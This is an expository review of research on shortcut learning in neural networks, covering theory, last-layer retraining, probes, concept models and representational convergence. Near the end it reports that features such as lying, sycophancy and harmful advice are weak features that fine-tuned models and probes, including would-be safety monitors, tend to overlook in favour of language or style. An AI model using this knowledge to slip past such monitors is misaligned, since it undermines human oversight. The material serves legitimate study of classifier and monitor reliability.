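3. The network becomes confident on all the examples where the shortcut works. Training makes only tiny corrections for examples that the network already gets right with confidence, so these examples stop teaching it XOR. The examples where the shortcut fails still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

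As *d* grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100 per cent where the shortcut works and to 0 per cent where it fails. This happens even when the network trains on roughly as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. The network could have learned XOR, but the shortcut removed most of the errors it would have learned from.

The theorem assumes error-free labels, fresh examples at every step, large batches and small starting weights. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it covers only data close to fully confounded. If λ stays fixed, the outcome can be different. The shortcut weights stop growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability, 1 − λ. After that, the examples where the shortcut fails keep producing errors that only XOR can remove. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified version of this case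 with a single unit, in which the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a training time of about

log(√γ / *w*₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where *w*₀ is the starting size of the XOR weight. If *w*₀ is 0.001, this gives about 16 units of time when the shortcut fails in one example in five, and about 50 when it fails in one in fifty. In simulations of the full network, some units did learn XOR when the shortcut failed often enough, while others kept the shortcut. For partly confounded data, then, a network that relies on the easier feature early in training won't necessarily do so at the end.

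Batch size may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that training on the whole data set at every step favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks learned the colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. Their proof assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, and that each example has exactly one feature of each kind. Their result doesn't directly contradict the XOR theorem, which requires batches large enough to behave much like the whole data set.

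### What a network learns fastest

Another approach breaks a network's output into patterns that training fits at different speeds. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In an extremely wide network, this kernel stays constant during training. The outputs on the training set then divide into separate patterns, called *eigenvectors*, each with a number called its *eigenvalue*. For squared error, the error in pattern *i* after time *t* shrinks by the factor

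e^(−ηκ_*i* *t*),

where κ_*i* is the eigenvalue and η is the step size. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then by the time its error has fallen to 1 per cent of its starting value, the other's is still at 63 per cent.

Lim and colleagues calculate these patterns, called *eigenfunctions* when the data are continuous, for a linear network whose examples fall into round clusters. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut gives the right answer. The patterns for these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

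These patterns can also keep more influence after training has finished. Suppose the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero, and the labels are +1 and −1. The output at the centre of a cluster that holds a fraction π of the examples then has size

π / (*V* + π),

where *V* is the average spread within clusters. If *V* is 0.05, the output is 0.9 for a cluster with 45 per cent of the examples but only 0.5 for one with 5 per cent. If the clusters have no spread, both outputs are 1. A shortcut's influence therefore depends on how scattered the examples are as well as on how common it is.

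In this calculation, the network favors the shortcut because more examples support it, so the calculation explains the effect of imbalance better than the effect of ease. However, Lim and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on several image datasets, including Waterbirds. They measured a feature's availability by how closely it matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and found that shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but more available.

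Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to study amplification in a wide two-layer network. In their analysis, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger α × μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes. In their data, a feature with predictivity 0.9 has μ of about 1.28 and one with predictivity 0.6 has μ of about 0.25. The weaker feature would therefore have to be amplified about five times as much for the network to be more sensitive to it.

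That figure is only a rough guide, because the proof replaces the exact kernel with a simpler formula and assumes very little spread within each class. With so little spread, both features would predict the label almost perfectly, so the result doesn't strictly apply to features that are right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues also warn that this kind of assumption is risky because real examples are quite scattered.

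### Features of adjustable difficulty

Paren's experiments use features whose difficulty can be set in advance. A *parity* feature depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of a *d*-bit string is odd. The network has to learn which bits matter. There are 70 possible choices for a string of 8 bits and 184,756 for a string of 20, so longer strings make a feature less available. Random errors in the labels lower its predictivity.

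In one experiment, Paren combined a feature that always gave the right answer with five shorter ones that were right only 60 per cent of the time. A plain feedforward network and a transformer both fitted 8,000 training examples almost perfectly. But once the reliable feature had ten or more bits, they usually failed to use it on new examples.

The easiest shortcuts were an exception. They did the least harm, though we would expect them to do the most if ease alone decided what networks learn. When the unreliable features had only two bits each, the networks could still use a 12-bit reliable feature and failed only once it reached 14 bits. This may be because shorter shortcuts also left fewer irrelevant bits for the network to memorise.

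More data could overcome the preference for an easier feature. When Paren paired two features, one of which was 85 per cent reliable, both the transformer and the feedforward network learned to use the more reliable one whenever they had at least 80,000 training examples. The transformer handled unreliable features better than the feedforward network did, but handled long ones worse. With unlimited fresh examples, the feedforward network got better at using the perfectly reliable feature, while the transformer often got worse within the same number of training steps.

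This makes it harder to claim that all networks rank features the same way from easy to hard. But it isn't a clean comparison of the two designs, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and Paren trained it with different settings. The features also included nothing like the colours and textures that make some properties of photographs easy to use.

### Rival meanings of "easy"

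The claim that networks learn the easier feature would be circular if "easier" just meant "whatever the network learns". Hermann and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning when they infer that the background in Waterbirds must be more available than the bird because the network relies on it more than its predictivity justifies. Their changes to the pictures avoid the problem because bird size can be measured before training.

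Paren lists several other definitions from the literature:

| A feature is easier if ... | How one could check |
|---|---|
| fewer straight pieces are enough to separate its classes | count the pieces, which is hard outside toy data |
| it consists of broad rather than fine detail | analyse the input's frequencies |
| a smaller network can learn it | train networks of different sizes |
| a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network | train a probe before training the network |
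| it depends on fewer directions in the input | analyse the data |
| a shorter program can compute it | estimate, since exact calculation is impossible |

Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. They may agree for colour and shape, but they clearly disagree for parity. A short program can count the ones among a given set of bits, yet networks have great difficulty learning which bits to count. Scimeca and colleagues describe their theory in terms of program length but measure the size of the network needed, so their results support the more modest claim that networks rely on features that small networks can learn.

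Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Li and colleagues describe three existing approaches, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails on new kinds of data, one with no causal link to the label, or one that tiny changes to the input can disrupt. They propose a definition based on which feature accounts for more of a network's mistakes, then prove that, if a core feature exists, any network that gets some answers right and some wrong relies on a shortcut relative to it. This definition is so broad that a shortcut needn't be an easy feature.

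### From toy data to real data

Colour had unusual advantages in the shapes experiment. Each object had one uniform colour on a black background, so a single pixel inside the object was enough to identify its colour, whereas identifying its shape required comparing many pixels. In ordinary photographs, colour varies with the light, and two objects of the same kind can have different colours. Preferences were also weaker on faces, which is a reason not to expect one feature to dominate everywhere.

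Evidence from natural images points in a similar direction. Networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. A hairless cat may therefore confuse such a network, because its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than a typical cat's. Texture covers the whole surface of an object, so it may well be easier for a network to pick up than shape. But nobody made the two features equally predictive in ImageNet, so networks may also rely on texture because it predicts the labels better.

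Earlier training can change which feature is easier. Hermann and colleagues found that training on ImageNet first reduced the effect of some changes to the background, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore them. Which feature is easier can also depend on the medium. The size of an object in an image has no obvious counterpart in text, where a network may rely on features such as single words instead of the meaning of a sentence. A ranking from one experiment therefore can't predict which feature another network will use unless someone first measures how available the features are to that network.

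### Failures without a matching feature

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that networks can also learn features that have no correlation with the label, so some failures don't involve a contest between two matching features. The paper proves this for two-layer nonlinear networks under a simplified model of how features make up an input.

Suppose half the pictures in a training set contain stripes, and stripes are equally common with squares and circles, so they don't help predict the label. A unit that is active mainly for squares still receives most of its corrections from pictures of squares. When one of those pictures contains stripes, training can strengthen the unit's response to stripes as well as to squares. Striped pictures of circles don't cancel this, because the unit is mostly inactive for them. If stripes later become much more common or more prominent,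 the unit may respond strongly to pictures that contain no square.

Removing every lookalike from the training data would not prevent this kind of failure, because stripes were never a lookalike. The failure also complicates the basic test, because a network may misclassify a blue square for reasons other than relying on colour. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce the internal activity of another network that did generalise to new kinds of data. The copies still failed to generalise, even though this training gave them much more detailed guidance than labels would.

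## The case that networks encode both features and use one

A network that relies on the shortcut may still compute the target in its earlier layers. The last layer of a classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. Suppose one activation in a bird classifier, *b*, is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for land birds, and another, *g*, is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer computes *b* + 2*g* and the network answers "waterbird" when the total is positive, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a land bird. The background determines every answer because *g* has the larger weight, even though *b* has the correct value for every bird.

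Which feature this network learned depends on whether we examine its internal representation or its output. The representation encodes both the bird and the background, but the output follows the background whenever the two indicate different labels.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found real networks much like this one. They used Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and sorted the pictures into four groups by bird and background. A network that had never seen a mismatched picture in training had a *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group it handled worst, of 38.4 per cent. This rose to 94 per cent when the same birds appeared on plain grey, about the same as for a network trained on a balanced set. A grey background is like setting *g* to roughly zero in the example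 above, so *b* determines the answer. They also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to its score for the bird alone plus its score for the background alone.

### Refitting the last layer

If the last layer is what goes wrong, replacing it should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the confounded data.
2. Freeze all the layers except the last, and discard the last.
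3. Collect a smaller set of labelled examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, with equal numbers from every group. These should preferably be examples the network hasn't trained on.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers, record the activations, and fit a new last layer that predicts the label from them.
5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after on a separate test set.

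They did this for two image tasks and two text tasks:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or land bird | background | 74.9 → 92.9% | 98.1 → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9 → 88.3% | 95.3 → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | words such as "never" | 65.9 → 74.7% | 82.8 → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1% | 92.1 → 87.2% |

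The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the groups with the largest errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6 per cent with Group DRO and 68.8 per cent with ordinary training. After the last layers were refitted, the Group DRO network scored 90 per cent and the ordinary one 91.1. Group DRO's original advantage therefore apparently came from better last-layer weights rather than better features. When the last layer was refitted to classify the background instead of the bird, a network trained on Waterbirds scored about 91 per cent.

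The same frozen layers can therefore support a bird classifier or a background classifier, depending on the labels used for refitting. The separating examples in step 3 train the last layer to use the feature the trainer wants. Refitting still requires such examples, but only the last layer has to learn from them.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't always help much. Kirichenko and colleagues examined an ImageNet network that classified by shape rather than texture in only 21.4 per cent of pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34 per cent, whereas training a whole network on those pictures gives 81.4 per cent.

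### How an imperfect link lets the target in

Refitting can only recover a feature that the frozen layers represent. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how a shortcut affects what a network represents, using features of adjustable difficulty. Most of their features were parities, like Paren's, and depended on a hidden set of entries in a string. The target feature always gave the correct label, and the shortcut agreed with it in a fraction *q* of the examples. They trained a small two-layer network, using fresh examples throughout.

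The network took longer to learn the target when the shortcut was simpler or *q* was higher. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the target caused a delay. Training time changed little as *q* rose to a certain point, then increased steeply. Yet the network eventually learned the target perfectly even when *q* was 0.99.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut and is exactly as confident in it as it should be, so that it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of *q*. In the fraction *q* of examples where the shortcut is right, the remaining error is 1 − *q*. In the other 1 − *q*, the error is *q*. Both kinds of error push the rest of the network towards the target, with a total strength of

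*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

If the shortcut were useless (*q* = 0.5), the push would be 0.5. Compared with that baseline, the shortcut multiplies the push by 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.36 when *q* is 0.9 and about 0.04 when *q* is 0.99. The network still learns the target, but from a signal about 25 times weaker when *q* is 0.99.

The network still encoded the shortcut after it learned the target. Its units divided into two sets, one responding to the shortcut's entries and one to the target's, and the shortcut units faded only when *q* was low, at around 0.6. Refitting worked mostly by reducing the last layer's weights on the shortcut units relative to the others. Qiu and colleagues add that shortcut units take up part of the network, so a very small network might never learn the target.

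All this assumes that the target predicts the label perfectly. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a simplified model in which both features are noisy. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to produce features good enough for refitting only if the target is less noisy than the shortcut. Careless labelling weakens the link between the target and the label, so it could remove that guarantee.

### When the link is perfect

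When *q* is 1, the factor 4*q*(1 − *q*) is zero. Once the network is fully confident in the shortcut, it makes no errors from which it could learn the target. But the calculation starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut, and no network becomes fully confident in a finite time. It may learn some of the target while its confidence is still growing, as the simple detector did when colour and shape were equally easy.

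Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with networks trained from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half held the target, which was a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the hardest. When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. After refitting, they could classify the 7s and 9s and the clothes with high accuracy, but the cars and trucks remained hard to recover. When the halves matched in 99 per cent of the training pictures, refitting worked almost as well for all three targets as training without the top half.

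So a network can encode the target even when its training data are fully confounded, provided the target isn't too much harder than the shortcut. If the target is harder than that, a few examples that separate the two can lead the network to encode it, although they may be too few to change the network's answers.

Waterbirds is much weaker evidence for this than it appears from the scores, because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted just its last layer on balanced pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 for the same design after training on Waterbirds. For a larger network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same kinds of bird, the figures were 94 and 94.3. Most of what refitting recovered was therefore already in the network before it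 was trained on any confounded data. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds even after refitting.

### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Qiu and colleagues found separate units for the target and the shortcut in a very small network. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) looked for such a division in larger image classifiers. One task was to recognise skin cancer in photographs. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half the photographs of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones, so a patch indicated a benign lesion. For testing, the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

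Each unit just before the last layer received a score between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM, a standard technique, highlighted the parts of each picture that most affected the unit, and the score was the share of the highlighted area that fell on the shortcut, averaged over 50 pictures.

In a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some units responded mainly to the patch and others to the lesion, while many in between alternated depending on the picture. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into tiles and combine information across all of them, had no clear set of shortcut units. Their average score was 0.23, and the highlighted areas were more spread out. In some parts of the transformer, tiles showing the lesion took much of their information from tiles showing the patch.

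Disconnecting the convolutional network's most patch-focused units raised its worst-group accuracy only from 37 to 40 per cent. Refitting the last layer raised it to 71 per cent and set 80 per cent of the layer's weights to zero, but the average score hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. In the transformer, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 16 to 76 per cent without lowering the average score. Refitting therefore finds a combination of mixed units in which the patch matters less, rather than simply selecting the units focused on the lesion. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le et al., 2023) had already found that refitted networks retain information about the shortcut.

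Units that encode both features also make a shortcut hard to remove. When Le and colleagues removed the connections that seemed to encode patches, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to about 49 per cent, so some of those connections had also helped the network recognise cancer.

The score measures which part of an image a unit responds to, but not which feature it responds to there. It can distinguish a patch from a lesion beside it, but it couldn't separate a square's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

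### Little data and strong confounding

The early successes of refitting relied on plenty of balanced data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested refitting under harsher conditions, with networks that started from random weights. Most of the training sets had only 800 images. In at least one class, the shortcut matched the label 98 per cent of the time, which left 8 mismatched images per confounded class. The exception was a medical set of ovarian follicle images, where the task was to judge maturity and the shortcut was size. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

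They compared several methods of correcting the same trained networks. One of them, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, alters training images until the network changes its answer. A second network, trained on balanced data, then checks whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The method in effect manufactures new separating examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of the nine datasets:

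| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Refitted last layer | Group DRO | Manufactured examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark (one class confounded) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; gender (both classes confounded) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Follicle maturity; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

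Refitting did badly partly because Delzer and Bender used images from the original training set, so that every method had the same data. The networks had usually memorised the 32 images available for refitting, so they made almost no errors that refitting could correct. The follicle network still misclassified nearly a fifth of its refitting images, and refitting helped it much more. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended using new images, and Delzer and Bender acknowledge that their choice probably weakened the method.

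The first network had encoded the square's brightness, despite the 4.8 per cent result. The method with manufactured examples also retrained only the last layer, on top of the same frozen layers, and it reached 88.3 per cent. The 32 memorised images were too few to recover the brightness information. Delzer and Bender suggest that refitting may fail on simple features because earlier layers separate them better than later ones do, but that can't be the main reason here.

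Manufactured examples didn't always help. In one set of tissue images, the shortcut was the tint produced by each hospital's equipment. There, manufactured examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while ordinary refitting raised it to 60.5 per cent. The smallest groups had only two validation images each, so the researchers had little basis for choosing the best version of most methods.

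### Can a probe show that a network has a concept?

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test what they encode. A refitted last layer is a probe for the target. If it succeeds, the activations encode information about the target, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the network had the target concept all along and failed to use it.

A probe's success alone shows less than that. The pixels of a picture already determine whether it shows a square, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to recognise squares from the pixels without the network. Researchers therefore usually use linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations. A network's last layer does the same, so the network could have used anything a linear probe can read if its final weights had been different. A linear probe's success therefore reveals something about how the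 network arranges its information, but it doesn't show that training on the task produced that arrangement, as the network never trained on Waterbirds demonstrates.

A probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Testing that requires an intervention, such as disconnecting units or removing the background. In the bird example, changing *b* would reverse the network's answer on a grey background but not on water or land, so the network does use *b*, but the background usually outweighs it.

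Philosophical theories of content differ on what such a network represents. By Dretske's standard, the bird classifier carries information about the bird but lacks the concept of a waterbird, since it classifies a land bird on water as a waterbird. Under Millikan's theory, *b* could have the content "waterbird" because the last layer uses it, but an activation that only the researcher's probe reads would have no content. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that information is present, but weak evidence of a concept unless there is also evidence that the network uses that information.

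### Concepts whose labels go together

The probe's own training data may also be confounded. *Concept bottleneck models* illustrate this problem. These networks first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as "black bill" and "yellow belly", and then use those predictions to identify a bird's species. This is meant to let people check the reasons for an answer. But the labels only record which concepts a picture contains, not where, so the network can learn to predict one concept from signs of another.

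In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and it still made two of these predictions after they removed the whole head. With traffic signs, removing the digit 1 barely affected the model's output for "1" or "2", while removing the digit 2 changed both.

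The researchers then generated pictures of six kinds of solid, so that they could control which ones appeared together. In one set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) were always both present or both absent. Their labels were therefore identical, and nothing in the training data indicated which output belonged to which shape. On new pictures where the shapes varied independently, the model recognised the torus 99.5 per cent of the time but the icosphere only 43.1 per cent, and its "icosphere" output had learned to detect rings. When cubes and spheres always appeared together in training, the model only partly learned each, scoring 66.1 per cent on cubes and 78.4 per cent on spheres.

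The damage could spread to concepts that weren't confounded. When cubes always appeared with toruses, the model failed to learn cubes, and its score for recognising cylinders also fell, to 77.2 per cent. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder score by 21 points. The shared network had probably never developed some features it needed for both cubes and cylinders.

Recognition of the icosphere declined only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, though the decline began at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to pictures that contained only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent.

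An ordinary test set would have hidden these failures, and a probe can fail in the same way. If every icosphere in a probe's training pictures appears with a torus, a probe for "icosphere" may detect the torus instead, so a high score won't show which shape the network encodes.

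## The case that large pretrained models learn the intended concept

Most of what refitting recovered from the Waterbirds networks came from their earlier training on ImageNet. For almost every task, large models now start with such *pretraining* on data far broader than the task itself. A language model, for example, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A trainer may then adjust its weights on labelled examples of one task, which is called *fine-tuning*.

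Suppose a trainer gives a pretrained model the red squares and blue circles. Its pretraining data probably included many blue squares and red circles, along with text that distinguishes shape from colour, so it doesn't have to learn the difference from the new examples. If the model can follow instructions, the trainer can also tell it to sort by shape, since the examples don't show which feature is intended.

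This argument requires that pretraining give the model the right concepts and that the model then apply the intended one to a confounded task. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. They reason that pictures and captions are both partial views of one reality, so models trained on either should recover its structure as they get larger.

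They give three reasons to expect this:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Grass may be good enough for finding cows in one set of photographs, but it won't help a model that also has to tell cows from sheep.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger networks can get closer to it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger with size, which would leave large networks with fewer solutions to settle on.

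Only the argument from many tasks gives a reason to expect networks to learn the intended concept rather than a shortcut. Simplicity bias could make every network converge on a shortcut such as colour. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument covers only systems that have to do many things well, and that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts.

To measure agreement between a vision model and a language model, they used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image *i*, let *V*(*i*) be the *k* images that the vision model places nearest to it, and *T*(*i*) the *k* images whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average overlap,

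*s* = (1/*n*) Σ |*V*(*i*) ∩ *T*(*i*)| / *k*,

with *n* = 1,024 and *k* = 10. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a major difference.

Their study of colour is more encouraging for the square detector's trainer, because it suggests that a model can learn a good deal about a visual feature from text alone. Models trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, and so does a model built from data on which colours occur together in images.

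### What the models agree about

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. A wider network describes each input with more numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance on some measures. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

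To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and calculate the score again many times. If τ is the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

*s*_corrected = max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

Gröger and colleagues corrected the alignment scores so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement still scores 1, then applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On neighbour overlap, Huh and colleagues' main measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because chance overlap is only *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of network width. The correction therefore removes much of the evidence that models share an overall arrangement,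 but not the evidence that they increasingly agree on which things are near each other. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim "Aristotelian" and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

Even neighbour overlap may overstate how similar two models are. With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might pick another car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. When the researchers expanded the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection,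 agreement held steady. The vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

That limits how much convergence can help when the data is confounded, because a lookalike often belongs to the same broad category as the target. Two models could both represent jadeite and nephrite as green stones without representing the difference between them in the same way.

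Researchers also dispute whether better language models still align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levelled off among recent ones when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, reply that it depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a knowledge test was 0.66 with careful, detailed captions written by people, 0.59 after another model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisier captions. The best alignment scores between vision and language models passed 0.3, well short of the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach. With good captions, better language models probably do align more closely with vision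 models, but the agreement is partial. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note more generally that the hypothesis claims full agreement, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, a far weaker standard.

Landau and Keren object that alignment leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, and their objection would apply even to a perfect alignment score. Two copies of a colour-driven square detector agree exactly, but we can't tell from their agreement whether the state they share represents "red", "square" or "red or square". Landau and Keren would look instead at how later parts of a model use a state and how that state contributes to success or failure at a task, much as Shea's theory of function suggests. They even doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task.

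Landau and Keren's argument seems right about content. It is weaker against the behavioural claim, because a trainer can use a representation that separates red from square regardless of what philosophers decide it represents. They also treat the finding by Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of the disjunction problem, which is a stretch, because shuffling exposes similarity that arises by chance between unrelated things. In a confounded training set, red and square do occur together, so correcting for chance would not remove their correlation.

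### Whether networks acquire human concepts

Models could converge with one another without learning the concepts people use. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence that networks learn human concepts and sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met.

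One argument in favour is that networks can be successfully reused on new tasks, where features that were accidents of one data set would be useless. Another argument draws on a method for testing which concepts a network uses. The method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, then moves the activations along that direction to see whether the network's answer changes. It showed that one classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines and another relied on gender to recognise aprons. But the method depends on its example pictures. If basketballs are the only orange things in them, the direction meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead.

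The main evidence against this view comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause large errors. Noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. One explanation is that networks use fine textures that people ignore but that predict the class in natural photographs. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human has, and speculates that the nonhuman concepts outnumber the human ones among the features useful for prediction.

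Freiesleben is more sceptical that single units store human concepts. One well-known study matched a unit to a concept if the image regions that activated the unit overlapped by as little as 4 per cent with the regions people had marked as showing that concept. The study linked up to 37 units in one network to aeroplanes, and later work found that removing units usually did little harm. But Freiesleben's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers trained on labels, and he expects models that generate images or text to be more promising.

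### A contest between 37 features

A 2026 study of *feature strength* tested what a pretrained language model learns from fully confounded text. It mainly tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, on 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and truthful or lying.

In one contest, every training passage was either Spanish code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations of values. Each of these pairs gave two contests, one for each way of matching the values in training, for a total of 1,326. One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the required features.

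The study compared three classifiers: the whole model fine-tuned to answer X or Y, a linear probe on the model's activations averaged over the passage, and a linear probe on the activations just before the model answers.

If a classifier gives probability *p* to one answer and 1 − *p* to the other, its *log-odds* for the first are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), measured in nats. Zero means no preference, and 3 nats means a probability of about 95 per cent. The result of a contest between features A and B, written *D*(A, B), is the average log-odds, over the two test combinations, for the answer that A suggests. For instance, if a classifier gives the answer that language suggests a probability of 0.95 on Spanish prose and 0.88 on English code, the log-odds are 2.9 and 2.0, and *D* is about 2.5 nats in favour of language.

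The study then gave each feature a single strength *s*, chosen so that across all the contests

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B.

The strengths work much like chess ratings. To test them, the study left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. The predictions were right for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probing. The ranking was also consistent. With fine-tuning, if A beat B and B beat C, then A beat C 98.4 per cent of the time. Passage length predicted the winner only 53 per cent of the time, so it can't explain the ranking.

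The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", spelling that replaces letters with digits. Both appear throughout the text. The weakest features included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI. Somebody building a safety monitor would want a classifier to detect these.

Making the lies more blatant only slightly moved models towards sorting passages by whether they were lies. In a test of lying against emotional tone, the fine-tuned model sorted a calm passage by its tone even though every sentence was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Intensifying the less favoured feature moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average, but moved the averaged probe by only 0.2. For comparison, when one feature was clearly favoured, the margin was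 5 to 20 nats or more.

A short calculation explains why the probe is so hard to move. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a list of numbers **a** and English by −**a**, while code shifts them by **b** and prose by −**b**. The training classes then sit at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, and a simple probe measures how far an input lies along the line between them. Spanish prose sits at **a** − **b**, so its score is proportional to

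(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

Whenever language shifts the activations more than code does, the score is positive and the probe relies on language. Researchers can measure availability this way before they train the probe, so the measure isn't circular. It worked less well for fine-tuned models, which often learned to use small planted marks, such as a single odd word, that hardly changed the average activations.

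A single number for each feature's strength doesn't fully predict which feature a model will learn. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the classes were "confident and happy" and "hedged and sad", but learned confidence when they were "confident and sad" and "hedged and happy". When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage.

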